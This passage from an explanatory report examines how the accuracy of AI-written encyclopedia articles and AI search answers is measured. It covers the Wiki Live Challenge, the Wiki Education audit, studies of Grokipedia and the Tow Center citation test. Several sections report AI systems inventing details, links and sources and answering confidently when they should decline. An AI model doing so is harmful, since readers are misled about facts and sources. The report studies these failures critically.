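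In *WikiGenBench* (2024), another early benchmark, methods that built articles from an outline produced more comprehensive text, while models with extra training on the task produced more verifiable text. Even the best methods fell short of the original Wikipedia articles in average quality.

### How the Wiki Live Challenge counts facts

The Wiki Live Challenge, published in February 2026, checked for facts instead of names. Wang and colleagues collected the Wikipedia articles created between March 1 and December 1, 2025, and found 304 that had become "Good Articles", a grade that requires a review against six criteria. They ranked these by number of web references and levels of sections, and kept 100. They call Good Articles the pinnacle of Wikipedia's quality, although Featured Article is a higher grade.

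In December 2025, the researchers had eleven systems write articles on the same subjects and told them not to search or read Wikipedia. The model Gemini 2.5 Flash then split each Wikipedia article into facts. The average number of facts per article ranged from 70 for food and agriculture to 224 for warfare. For each fact, a program picked the ten most relevant statements from the system's article, and Gemini checked whether any of them confirmed or contradicted the fact.

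In the benchmark's two main formulas, *F* is the list of facts in the Wikipedia article, *G* is the system's article, *S* is the list of its statements with their citations, and *R* is the text of the cited pages.

- Fact(*f*, *G*) = 1 if a statement in *G* confirms the fact *f*. It is 0 if *G* contradicts *f*, and also 0 if *G* doesn't mention it.
- Coverage = (1 / |*F*|) × the sum of Fact(*f*, *G*) over all facts *f* in *F*.
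- Reference accuracy = (1 / |*S*|) × the sum of Fact(*s*, *R*) over all statements *s* in *S*.

Reference accuracy is a support rate, because each statement is checked only against the page it cites. Wang and colleagues also report two conflict rates, one against Wikipedia and one against the cited pages. Their "leakage rate" is the share of statements that cited the forbidden Wikipedia article.

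| System | Coverage (%) | Support rate (%) | Conflict with Wikipedia (%) | Conflict with own sources (%) | Leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 30.76 | 41.68 | 7.79 | 4.58 | 14.74 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 29.21 | 28.27 | 7.74 | 3.04 | 33.77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 28.83 | 66.98 | 7.62 | 4.23 | 23.35 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 25.12 | 57.44 | 9.12 | 3.95 | 0.83 |
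| Doubao Deep Research | 22.97 | 37.05 | 9.78 | 4.65 | 0.00 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 22.73 | – | 9.89 | – | – |
| Qwen-3-max Deep Research | 22.22 | 61.44 | 10.41 | 6.87 | 4.67 |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 20.96 | 67.60 | 10.45 | 3.14 | 0.09 |
| Grok Deep Search | 20.73 | 60.63 | 11.40 | 4.96 | 0.00 |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 7.08 | 7.34 | 24.69 | 2.94 | 1.13 |
| Deep Researcher | 5.62 | – | 9.98 | – | – |

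Coverage and support are largely unrelated here. LangChain, an open-source framework for research agents, had the highest support rate when it ran on GPT-5, but it covered fewer facts than Perplexity, which had one of the lowest support rates. Perplexity's coverage and support rates both happen to be close to 29 percent.

The two systems with very low coverage seem to have done little research. Deep Researcher, a small open-source model, typically stopped after a few steps and left its articles incomplete. Generating 100 articles with LangChain cost about $11 using GPT-4.1 and $461 using GPT-5.

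### Why 28.83 percent coverage isn't 28.83 percent accuracy

The results for Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research are easiest to understand as counts. Suppose a Wikipedia article contains 150 facts, and the agent's article on the same subject contains 200 statements, all cited.

| Measure | Result (%) | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 28.83 | About 43 of Wikipedia's 150 facts appear in the agent's article |
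| Support rate | 66.98 | The cited pages support about 134 of the agent's 200 statements |
| Conflict with Wikipedia | 7.62 | About 15 of the 200 statements contradict Wikipedia |
| Conflict with own sources | 4.23 | About 8 of the 200 statements contradict the pages they cite |

Coverage is a form of recall, the share of Wikipedia's facts that the agent included. The agent left out most of the other 107 facts, but an omission isn't a false statement. Only about 15 of the agent's 200 statements contradicted Wikipedia, whereas calling it "28 percent accurate" would suggest that more than 140 were wrong.

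The remaining 185 or so may not all be true. Some agree with Wikipedia, but others concern things the Wikipedia article doesn't mention, and the benchmark doesn't measure how many of those are right. The agent's accuracy could therefore be well below 92 percent, but it can't be estimated from coverage.

Gemini 3 Pro's coverage score, the share of facts it found, was 28.83 percent. Sources supported 66.98 percent of its cited statements and contradicted 4.23 percent, which leaves 28.79 percent that were neither supported nor contradicted. The two figures are close by coincidence, but someone who remembered only "about 29 percent" could confuse the share of facts found with the share of statements without backing.

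It is not entirely clear what the conflict rate with Wikipedia measures. Wang and colleagues define it as a share of the system's statements, but the only comparison with Wikipedia they describe starts from Wikipedia's facts. If the rate is instead a share of those facts, Gemini's article confirmed 28.83 percent of them, contradicted 7.62 percent and didn't settle the rest. It would then have been right about roughly four fifths of the facts it confirmed or contradicted, again far more than 28 percent.

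To measure an article's accuracy, an evaluator has to start from the model's statements. *LLMpedia* (2026) did this for about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles that models wrote from memory. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia or selected web pages confirmed 68.4 percent of the claims by GPT-5-mini, a small model without access to search. The study aimed to measure how much of what a model writes is true, which did not require deciding what a complete article should contain.

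### What can raise or lower a coverage score

The formula gives zero for both omissions and contradictions, so it can't distinguish a cautious article from a misleading one. If a lighthouse article has ten facts and a system gets three right, its coverage is 30 percent whether it leaves out the other seven or gets them wrong, although a reader would much prefer the omissions.

A longer article can also score higher on coverage, because it has more chances to match a fact and the score does not penalise extra statements, even wrong ones. Shao and colleagues had limited both sides to about 3,000 words. Wang and colleagues report neither how long the systems' articles were nor how many statements they contained, so part of the difference between 21 and 31 percent could be due to length.

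A coverage score also treats every fact as equally important. For the article "Parasitic ant", which the paper examines closely, all the systems gave the general definitions and did well on the section about methods. They did badly on phylogeny (how the species are related) and defence, and all of them left out exact quantities such as gene counts. A reader who wanted an introduction to parasitic ants might not need the gene counts.

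The Good Article criteria don't require every such detail either. An article must address the main aspects of its topic "without going into unnecessary detail", so two articles could both meet the criteria and share only some of their facts. Wang and colleagues picked the articles with the most references and the deepest structure. Those articles are probably unusually detailed, although a subject with many references online should be easier for an agent to research.

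Two features of the matching program probably lower the scores a little. First, it confirms a fact only if a single statement supports all of it. If the fact from Wikipedia is that the lighthouse opened in 1871 and burned down in 1902, a system that puts the opening and the fire in separate sentences may get no credit. Second, the program checks each fact against only ten statements, so it misses any match that isn't among them.

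The ban on Wikipedia complicates the comparison further. The three systems with the highest coverage, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Perplexity and Gemini 3 Pro, are also the three that most often cited the forbidden article. Wang and colleagues removed the statements that cited it before they calculated coverage. This seems like the right decision, but it can distort the score in either direction:

- It can lower the score, because a system might have found the same fact elsewhere if it hadn't read it on Wikipedia. A third of Perplexity's statements cited the article, so its 29.21 percent describes only what was left after their removal.
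- It can raise the score of a system that read the Wikipedia article and cited another page for what it found there, since those statements stay in.

Wang and colleagues argue from Perplexity's results that access to Wikipedia doesn't guarantee a good article. The quality of Perplexity's writing supports this claim, but its coverage score doesn't, because they removed the statements that cited Wikipedia before scoring coverage.

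### Problems with the support rates

Wang and colleagues describe the support rate as a supplementary rather than definitive measure. Some cited pages were behind paywalls, and the evaluators couldn't see how the commercial systems attached citations to their text. The paper reports no rate for two open-source systems because their citations were too badly formatted to extract.

Citation placement probably affected the reported scores. Like Onweller's program, the extraction model assigned each citation to all the uncited statements before it. When a system cites rarely, a single page may have to support a whole section. This would help explain why LangChain with GPT-4.1, which gave few citations, had a support rate of only 7.34 percent.

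The same system had the lowest conflict rate with its own sources, 2.94 percent, and the highest with Wikipedia, 24.69 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that it followed its sources faithfully but that the sources were wrong. This is hard to believe, because its sources neither supported nor contradicted about 90 percent of its cited statements. The low conflict rate more likely means that the sources didn't address most of those statements.

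### Who checked the model judges

Wang and colleagues had people check one of the benchmark's two parts, the one that judges writing quality. In that part, Gemini 2.5 Pro chooses which of two articles, the system's or Wikipedia's, better meets each of 39 criteria. Annotators with PhD-level training judged ten pairs of articles on the same criteria, and Gemini's choices matched theirs in 83.6 percent of the 390 comparisons. Guessing would have matched about 50 percent.

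The paper reports no such check for the part that measures coverage, support and conflict. A different and cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, both extracted the facts and matched them, and its error rate is unknown. If people had checked a sample, the team could have corrected the scores for the judge's errors. Without that check, a difference of two or three points between systems means very little, but only a very inaccurate judge would score 80 percent coverage as 29 percent.

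A judge can rate an article highly for coverage even when it leaves out most of the facts. In the writing scores, Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research beat the Wikipedia article on 67 percent of the criteria for breadth, such as addressing the main aspects of the topic, but it covered only 29 percent of the facts. This is possible because an article can address every important aspect and give few details about each. The same explanation probably applies to STORM, which was rated 4.88 out of 5 for coverage but had an entity recall of 14 percent.

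### How far the gap to human work is real

Wang and colleagues conclude that current agents are far from matching the expert-level research behind Wikipedia's articles. Their main evidence is that even the best system found less than a third of the facts. The articles were recent, had been reviewed, and covered 15 fields. The systems had access to the web, where a Good Article's sources are often available. They failed most consistently on precise quantities and specialist terms.

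The case that AI agents are behind Wikipedia is weaker for writing. Across all 39 criteria, Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research beat the Wikipedia article 58 percent of the time and LangChain with GPT-5 beat it 54 percent of the time. The other systems won between 2 and 35 percent of their comparisons. The judge came from the same family of models as the leading system, which may have raised that system's score.

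The paper also finds that systems wrote better articles in categories with more page views, and infers that popular subjects are easier to research. The reported correlation of 0.48 can be reproduced from the averages for the 15 categories, but it falls to about 0.1 when "philosophy and religion" is excluded. Other studies have found that popularity clearly affects accuracy, but this one adds little to that evidence.

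The biggest gap in the evidence is that no subject has a second human-written article for comparison. Suppose an experienced editor researched parasitic ants without looking at Wikipedia. An agent's score of 29 percent would look fairly good if the editor covered 45 percent of the facts in the existing article, but poor if the editor covered 85 percent. Nobody has run that test, so it isn't clear what score an agent would need to match a person.

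A comparison with human work can change how a result looks. The Signpost (2024), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, describes a study in which people graded gene articles written by an AI system called WikiCrow and the matching Wikipedia articles in the same way. In WikiCrow's articles, 13.5 percent of statements had a citation that didn't support them, compared with 24.9 percent in Wikipedia's. The researchers warned that the result applied only to their system and to articles about genes. It also measures whether citations support the statements, not how much the articles leave out.

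A checklist removes the need for a reference article. In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues check reports against a list of points that a good answer should cover, so an omission counts only if someone decided in advance that the point was important. The drawback is that the score depends on who wrote the list, whereas a Wikipedia article is written independently of the test.

Although my reading of the evidence is hard to separate from these choices, agents do seem to leave out a great deal of detail that Wikipedia's editors find and include. The STORM editors noticed the omissions without counting them. It is less clear how large the gap is now. Wang and colleagues plan to keep adding new articles and systems, but no later round seems to have appeared, so the newest agent with a coverage score is the one Google built on Gemini 3 Pro in 2025.

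### Are models "20 to 30 percent accurate"?

Web and news searches find no public statement that language models are "20 to 30 percent accurate" at writing encyclopedia articles or citing sources.

Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales gives no such figure in his published remarks on the subject. In June 2026 he told the news agency AFP that newer models hallucinate less but that the problem is still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). At a summit in India earlier that year, he said that Wikipedia wouldn't consider letting an AI write its articles.

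The nearest published figure appears in Gizmodo's report on that summit, *An Unbothered Jimmy Wales Calls Grokipedia a ‘Cartoon Imitation’ of Wikipedia*. Gizmodo, not Wales, adds that a 2025 OpenAI study found hallucination rates as high as 79 percent in some tests. If that is a share of all questions, at most 21 percent of the answers were right. The number appears to be OpenAI's result for o4-mini, a small model, on the deliberately difficult SimpleQA questions without search, so it is weak evidence about articles written from web sources.

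Among the published results, the coverage scores in the Wiki Live Challenge best fit the range of 20 to 30 percent. Nine of the eleven scores lie between 20.7 and 30.8 percent, and they are for encyclopedia articles. There is no evidence that anyone shortened "covered 20 to 30 percent of Wikipedia's facts" to "20 to 30 percent accurate", though it would be easy to do.

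## Audits of AI-written encyclopedia articles

Audits check articles that were already online, whereas in a benchmark researchers choose the subjects and have a model write the articles. The audited articles come from Wikipedia or from Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. In one set of 178 Wikipedia articles, 7 percent had fake sources, but more than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited real sources for information the sources didn't contain.

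### The Wiki Education audit

Those figures come from Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). Wiki Education runs programs that teach newcomers, mostly university students, to write for Wikipedia, and it brings in about 19 percent of the English edition's new active editors. It checked its own participants' work in three steps:

1. Sage Ross, its chief technology officer, listed all 3,078 new articles that participants had created since 2022.
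2. Ross ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178 articles, about 6 percent, and none of these dated from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.
3. About half of the staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the flagged articles.

The staff expected many made-up references but found few. Far more often, they found a plausible statement cited to a real, relevant-looking source that didn't contain it.

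| Problem | Articles | Share of the 178 flagged | Share of all 3,078 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake sources | about 12 | 7% | at least 0.4% |
| Failed verification | at least 119 | more than 67% | at least 3.9% |

An evaluator who only checked whether the sources existed would have passed 93 percent of the flagged articles, but less than a third would have passed if the evaluator had opened the sources. The shares in the last column are minimums, because the staff didn't check the other 2,900 articles.

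The 7 percent also isn't comparable with the fabrication rates from closed-book tests, which are shares of references. It is a share of articles, so an article with one fake reference counts the same as an article with twenty.

The audit is good evidence that the text was unverifiable, but it didn't measure how much of it was wrong. Wiki Education nevertheless calls the articles a contribution to misinformation and concludes that chatbots can't write accurate, verifiable text for Wikipedia.

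### How far to trust the two-thirds

Wiki Education published no rule for when an article fails, so one unsupported sentence may have been enough. However, according to the post, nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the flagged articles. More than half of the flagged articles would therefore have failed even under a rule that required nearly all of an article's cited sentences to fail.

Under a strict rule, the failure rate would be close to 100 percent. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), a summary of a panel discussion, the art historian Oliver Wunsch says that every flagged text from his courses has failed verification in some way. The missing rule therefore matters, but the result would not be good under any rule.

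This failure rate is worse than most of the benchmark results. For the leading deep research agents that Onweller and colleagues tested, the cited pages supported 39 to 77 percent of claims. Differences between the models used may explain much of the gap. Wiki Education doesn't report which chatbots the students used, what they asked for or whether search was on, and some of the articles were written when many chatbots couldn't search. A student might also have asked for the text first and the references afterwards, which can easily produce real sources that don't support the text.

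The people who wrote the articles were also new to Wikipedia and writing mostly for a course. Wiki Education thinks longtime editors are unlikely to paste in a chatbot's text without checking the sources, so the rate is weak evidence of what an experienced editor would produce with the same tools.

### What a detector selects

An audit of AI-written Wikipedia articles has to identify them first, and detectors can miss AI writing or flag human writing by mistake. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff used two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, set to wrongly flag about 1 percent of human-written articles. The detectors flagged about 5 percent of new English articles from August 2024. At those rates, up to one in five flagged articles could be human-written, so an audit of flagged articles could include human writing.

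Pangram seems to do much better on this count. It had a clean result for articles from before ChatGPT, and when a team that included Princeton researchers ran student edits from 2015 onwards through it, it classed all those from before ChatGPT as human. It did raise false alarms on bibliographies and outlines, which contain little ordinary prose. Pangram's maker gives Wiki Education free access, which is a reason to treat the praise with some care, but people found the citation failures by reading the sources.

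The other mistake, missing AI text, probably affects the two-thirds figure more. An article that a student drafted with a chatbot and then rewrote sentence by sentence with the source open would be less likely to trigger the detector and less likely to fail verification. The flagged articles are therefore a fair sample of text that students pasted in with few changes, but not of everything they wrote with some AI help.

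The audit also had no comparison group. Human editors also cite sources that don't support the text, and the staff didn't check unflagged student articles the same way. It seems very unlikely that nearly every cited sentence fails in ordinary student work, but the human rate is unknown, so it can't be subtracted from the two-thirds.

Wikipedia's volunteers also treat a detector's result as a reason to check an article. 林 (2026) reports in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that even a very high detector score is not a valid ground for deleting an English Wikipedia article without discussion. Volunteers still have to open the sources. When they checked an AI-written passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata*, they found that its German and French sources existed but were off topic, and that the French one was about a different species.

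### Less flagged text, but no new failure rate

After the audit, Wiki Education began running participants' edits through Pangram in near real time and emailing anyone whose text it flagged. In the second half of 2025, this produced 1,406 alerts, 22 percent of them for live articles and the rest for drafts and exercises. Based on the earlier trend, staff had expected about 25 percent of participants to add AI text to live articles, but only 5 percent did. The 22 and 25 percent figures describe how people used AI, not how accurate the text was.

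Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), an update from July, reports that the flagged share of student work peaked in spring 2025 and had since fallen to just above 10 percent. Staff now remove flagged text from live articles. Students can restore it only after quoting the source paragraph that supports each claim.

That procedure should produce the data needed for a second verification rate, but the update doesn't include one. The update also can't show how much of the decline is real, because Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses, and programs that disguise such text are getting better. If students have moved to those programs, the flagged share would fall even if they used AI as much as before.

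The most recent evidence is an opinion Ross gave at the panel discussion in September 2026. Ross said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail completely at connecting a particular claim to a particular source. This fits the benchmark results, in which support rates are far lower than the share of links that work. But the only measured failure rate is still for articles from the summer of 2025 or earlier.

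### How Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia

Grokipedia opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, all of which xAI's model Grok had written or adapted. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded nearly all of them and compared them with the Wikipedia articles of the same title. They split the texts into overlapping passages, used a small model to represent the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers, and measured how similar the lists were. Identical passages score 1. The 56 percent of articles that credit Wikipedia averaged 0.90, and the rest averaged 0.77.

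Some passages were word-for-word copies. In both encyclopedias, the article on an Indian power station contains the same error, "Commissioned on 1996". Copying preserves Wikipedia's errors along with its correct facts, so a high score is no evidence that Grokipedia checked anything. Small factual errors also barely lower the score, so an article that dated the opening of the Skarrow Point lighthouse to 1817 would score almost as high as one with the correct year, 1871.

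Triedman and Mantzarlis also compared the websites that the two encyclopedias cite. They used Wikipedia editors' ratings of 880 frequently discussed websites and a separate set of scores from outside raters. Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise.

| Measure | Wikipedia (%) | Grokipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sites that Wikipedia's editors call "generally reliable" | 12.7 | 7.7 |
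| Citations to sites they call "generally unreliable" | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| Articles that cite at least one blacklisted site | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| Citations to sites that outside raters score at 0.6 or higher, out of 1 | 27.4 | 21.3 |

By both standards, Grokipedia's sources are worse. Most citations lead to websites that aren't on the editors' list, so the low percentages for good sources don't mean that most of Wikipedia's sources are bad. Two of the figures happen to fall between 20 and 30 percent, but they describe the reputation of websites. Triedman and Mantzarlis didn't check whether the cited pages supported the articles, and an article can misquote a good newspaper or use a mediocre website carefully.

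### Political slant is a separate question from accuracy

Musk presented Grokipedia as a corrective to Wikipedia's politics, so several studies have compared how the two describe political subjects. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a program that estimates how likely each sentence's writer is to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. They defined a biography's lean as its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability.

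In February 2026, Grokipedia's biography leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89 percent of 572 Republicans and 53 percent of 590 Democrats. Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, biographies on both sites leaned further right for more conservative politicians, but the increase was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Grokipedia seems to have partly rewritten its articles in March, but the results in November were almost the same. Biographies of Republicans whose races had attracted money from Musk's political action committee showed no extra shift.

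One of Koch and Posztos's examples is about Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, who signed a law in 2019 banning most abortions. Wikipedia reports the signing, while Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling DeWine "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The program estimated the probability that the author was conservative as almost 0 for Wikipedia's sentence and almost 1 for Grokipedia's, yet both sentences can be true and well sourced. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the program can't distinguish an author who takes sides from one who describes a politician's position.

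Results on tone are less consistent. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found that the two encyclopedias give much the same account of who did what, but that Grokipedia's language is more moralised and more focused on conflict. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, summarise a comparison of 395 article pairs that found more praise and less emphasis on controversy in Grokipedia's articles on US politics. The choice of articles and grading model may explain the disagreement. None of these studies counts factual errors.

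### A measured accuracy rate for Grokipedia

*LLMpedia*, a project that had models write encyclopedia articles from memory, also checked claims from Grokipedia. Its sample was the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles that also exist on Grokipedia. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, extracted up to ten claims from each Grokipedia article and checked them once against the Wikipedia article and once against up to three pages from a set of 133 selected websites. The project ran the same test on its own articles on the same subjects, written by GPT-5-mini.

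| Articles | Checked against | True (%) | False (%) | Unverifiable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokipedia | Wikipedia | 79.1 | 1.8 | 19.1 |
| Grokipedia | Selected websites | 73.4 | 1.7 | 24.9 |
| LLMpedia | Wikipedia | 86.0 | 0.8 | 13.3 |
| LLMpedia | Selected websites | 76.3 | 0.7 | 23.0 |

Between 21 and 27 percent of Grokipedia's claims were not confirmed, depending on the evidence used, but fewer than 2 percent contradicted that evidence. The same results could be used to criticize Grokipedia, since about a quarter of its claims were unconfirmed, or to defend it, since 97 percent of the claims the judge could settle were judged true.

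The unverifiable share depends a good deal on how much evidence the judge had. Grokipedia's articles in this sample averaged 7,376 words, and three web pages can't cover everything in an article that long. Agreement with Wikipedia is also an odd test for an encyclopedia that copied so much from it, since an error copied from Wikipedia counts as true.

The false rate is uncertain. A person reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts against Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, and counted 24 false claims where the judge had counted 33. False claims that the judge accepted could change the rate most, because the judge accepted so many claims. If one in 33 of the accepted claims were false, Grokipedia's false rate would rise from 1.8 to about 4 percent, and a check of this size can't rule that out.

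The most-edited articles are also about famous subjects, on which models generally do best. *LLMpedia* compares the project's own system with a rival, so the system's lead of 3 to 7 points should be tested independently.

### People who checked the articles about themselves

The subject of a biography can spot errors that no web search would contradict. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) checked Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about himself. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, found 32 errors, about one for every 175 words. In seven of them, Grok seemed to have made up a detail, such as an award from Manhattan College.

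Those seven are 22 percent of the 32 errors. The share of the article that was wrong is unknown, because Adair didn't count its correct statements. A check like the one in *LLMpedia* can miss inventions, such as the award from Manhattan College that Adair never won. No website is likely to state that he didn't win it, so a judge would probably class the claim as unverifiable and leave it out of the false rate.

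A second Grokipedia article, titled "Bill Adair", merges the journalist with a baseball player and coach of the same name who died in 2002. According to the article, the journalist spent 19 years in the minor leagues and briefly managed the Chicago White Sox. Adair gave up counting the errors in this article.

Adair found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him, but he thinks that it gives too much space to trivial events and too little to important ones, and that it lacks any criticism of his work. Grokipedia's version is repetitive (it explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times), but Adair argues that Grokipedia adds content and context that Wikipedia often lacks, because Grok is good at finding details in obscure parts of the web. A coverage score based on Wikipedia's article would not count these additions.

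Savage (2026), a *New York Times* reporter, found that the Grokipedia article about him got the basic facts of his biography right, but in *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* he writes that it was full of disinformation that served a conservative viewpoint. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, checked a 5,901-word article about himself. In *Grokipedia*, he lists several kinds of error and assumes that the article is fairly representative of the site. There is little reason to think so, because these articles are all about well-known people with strong views on the subject who chose to write about what they found.

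PolitiFact found a citation error in Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist. Grokipedia had copied the article from Wikipedia and added that her father died in May 2021. The footnote for that claim leads to a 2017 list of the best Canadian indie rock songs, published while he was still alive.

### English Wikipedia's guideline of March 2026

English Wikipedia already had a rule about AI-written articles when the Wiki Education audit came out. Willison (2025) quotes the November 2025 version, which said only that editors should not use language models to create new articles from scratch. Volunteer editors accepted a broader rule on March 20, 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Quartz gives the vote as 40 to 2.

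Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models says that such text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies". For that reason, "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited". It now covers existing articles as well as new ones, and allows two exceptions:

- Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and may adopt some of them after reviewing them, as long as the model adds no content of its own. By the end of the month, as Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) shows, the wording had narrowed from "refinements" to "basic copyedits".
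- Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under a separate guideline. They need to know the source language well enough to check the result.

The guideline also warns that some people naturally write like a language model, so style alone doesn't justify sanctions against an editor.

The guideline cites no error rate. "Often" is the editors' summary of what they had seen, and their public reasons were largely about workload. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that Lebleu, the editor who proposed the rule, says an AI agent can run all day and cause far more disruption than a person. A suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles earlier that month. *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that editors had agreed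 something had to change, but previous proposals failed because editors found each text too vague or too rigid.

Wikipedia's essay on large language models explains how AI-written text adds to editors' workload. Editors expect each other to put real effort into what they add so that nobody else has to clean up after them, but a chatbot writes in seconds what takes someone else hours to check. A higher share of supported citations would help less than one might expect, because even if nine out of ten were sound, someone would still have to open all ten to find the bad one.

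Some editors' main objection to AI-written articles is that people didn't write them, rather than that they are inaccurate. The editor Barkeep49 told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians that people write their content, and IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the guideline's aim as protecting a "purely human-written corpus". Evidence that newer models rarely violate the content policies would undermine the guideline's stated reason but wouldn't address this objection.

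### The case for limited use

Wiki Education, which found the failures, also produced the strongest evidence for allowing some AI use. In the autumn of 2025, it asked students in seven classes to fill in an anonymous form each time they used an AI tool for their Wikipedia work. In 87 percent of 102 responses, students said the tool had helped. They used AI to find gaps in articles, locate sources, compare a draft with the assignment's requirements and correct grammar, and none reported using it to draft text.

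This survey was informal. Some students answered several times, they knew that their instructors discouraged drafting with AI, and a tool can feel helpful when its advice is wrong. But the uses they describe avoid the main problem in the audit. A student who opens an irrelevant source suggested by a chatbot notices the mistake and loses a few minutes, but when the chatbot writes the sentence and adds the footnote, the mistake goes unnoticed until someone else opens the source.

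Jimmy Wales takes a similar position. He opposes letting AI write articles, but InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) reports that he thinks agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. Adair's point about obscure details suggests a similar use, in which a model finds the material and an editor decides what belongs in the article.

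The exception for translation is harder to defend on these grounds, because the model writes the translated text. 404 Media has reported that AI translations added errors to Wikipedia articles. OKA, a group whose translators work with language models, responded by requiring them to have a second model check each finished draft for discrepancies with the original. OKA says early results are good but hasn't ruled out adding human review. Wiki Education advises its own participants against AI translation and AI copyediting, although the guideline allows both.

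## Audits of AI answers about the news

Many of the figures that people quote about AI and citations come from journalists who tested chatbots on the news. In one test, published in March 2025, eight AI search tools gave wrong answers to more than 60 percent of requests. A larger study that October found "significant issues" in 45 percent of answers. Neither figure is a rate of factual errors. The October study rated factual accuracy separately and found serious errors in about 17 percent of answers.

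These audits get more attention than academic benchmarks, partly because news organisations run them and report on them. They also test products that the public uses and grade whole answers, so the results are easy to summarise in a headline. People then apply the figures to AI writing in general, even though news is unusual in that an answer that was correct when a model was trained can be wrong a month later.

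### The Tow Center test

Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism describe the March test in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review. They randomly chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight search-enabled tools, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They made 1,600 requests in all.

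They graded each response by hand on whether it had the right article, publisher and link:

- **Correct:** all three were right.
- **Correct but incomplete:** some were right and the rest were missing.
- **Partially incorrect:** some were right and others were wrong.
- **Completely incorrect:** all three were wrong or missing.
- **Not provided:** the tool gave no information.
- **Crawler blocked:** the publisher had told the tool's crawler, the program that collects web pages, to stay away.

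The share of wrong answers ranged from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. These figures presumably include partially incorrect answers, although the article isn't explicit about this. If so, an answer could name the right article and publisher and still count as wrong because of a bad link. This would matter most for Grok 3, which often identified an article correctly and then made up its address. Of its 200 responses, 154 cited links that led to error pages.

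The tools seldom expressed uncertainty. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 excerpts, signalled a lack of confidence 15 times and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot was the only tool that declined more often than it answered. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave both more right answers and more wrong answers than their free counterparts because they declined less often.

Some of the excerpts came from publishers that had blocked a tool's crawler. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar didn't expect the tools to identify all of these, but expected them to say when they couldn't. The 60 percent therefore includes cases where a tool should have declined to answer. Crawler access doesn't fully explain the results. Ten of the 20 publishers allowed Google's crawler for Gemini, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from *National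 Geographic*, which had blocked Perplexity's crawler.

### How far the task resembles ordinary use

The Tow Center's test fits a reader who has a quotation and wants to find its source. Most people who use a chatbot for news ask a question instead, and the chatbot picks the pages it cites, so a correct link is much easier to provide. The Tow Center concedes that its design "may not reflect typical user behavior" and says the findings shouldn't be extended to all models or news organisations.

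The test also required the tools only to find an article. It didn't check whether a source supported a statement, as the 2023 study of four search engines did, or whether the statement was true.

Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. The failures are hard to excuse because the articles were easy to find. But this selection also guaranteed Google a perfect score, so the result can't show how much better Google would do on excerpts chosen at random.

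### What became of the 60 percent

Within weeks, news sites were repeating the figure separately from the task that produced it. TechSpot wrote that AI search engines are inaccurate 60 percent of the time, in a sentence that did not mention excerpts. Gizmodo said that AI search engines invented sources for 60 percent of queries, but invented links were common only for Grok 3 and Gemini. Many of the other errors involved real articles. DeepSeek, for example, credited 115 of its 200 excerpts to the wrong source.

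Enterprise AI World's column *What Consumer AI Gets Wrong* took the figure from an Ars Technica report on the test, not from the test itself. It described generative AI results as "up to 60% wrong" and reasoned that consumer AI may be wrong more often than right. "Up to" presents an average as a maximum, but Grok 3 was wrong 94 percent of the time. The larger change is that the column applied the figure to consumer AI in general, while the test covered AI tools looking for a news article. Fortune (2025) stayed closer to the test and emphasised how rarely the tools declined to answer.

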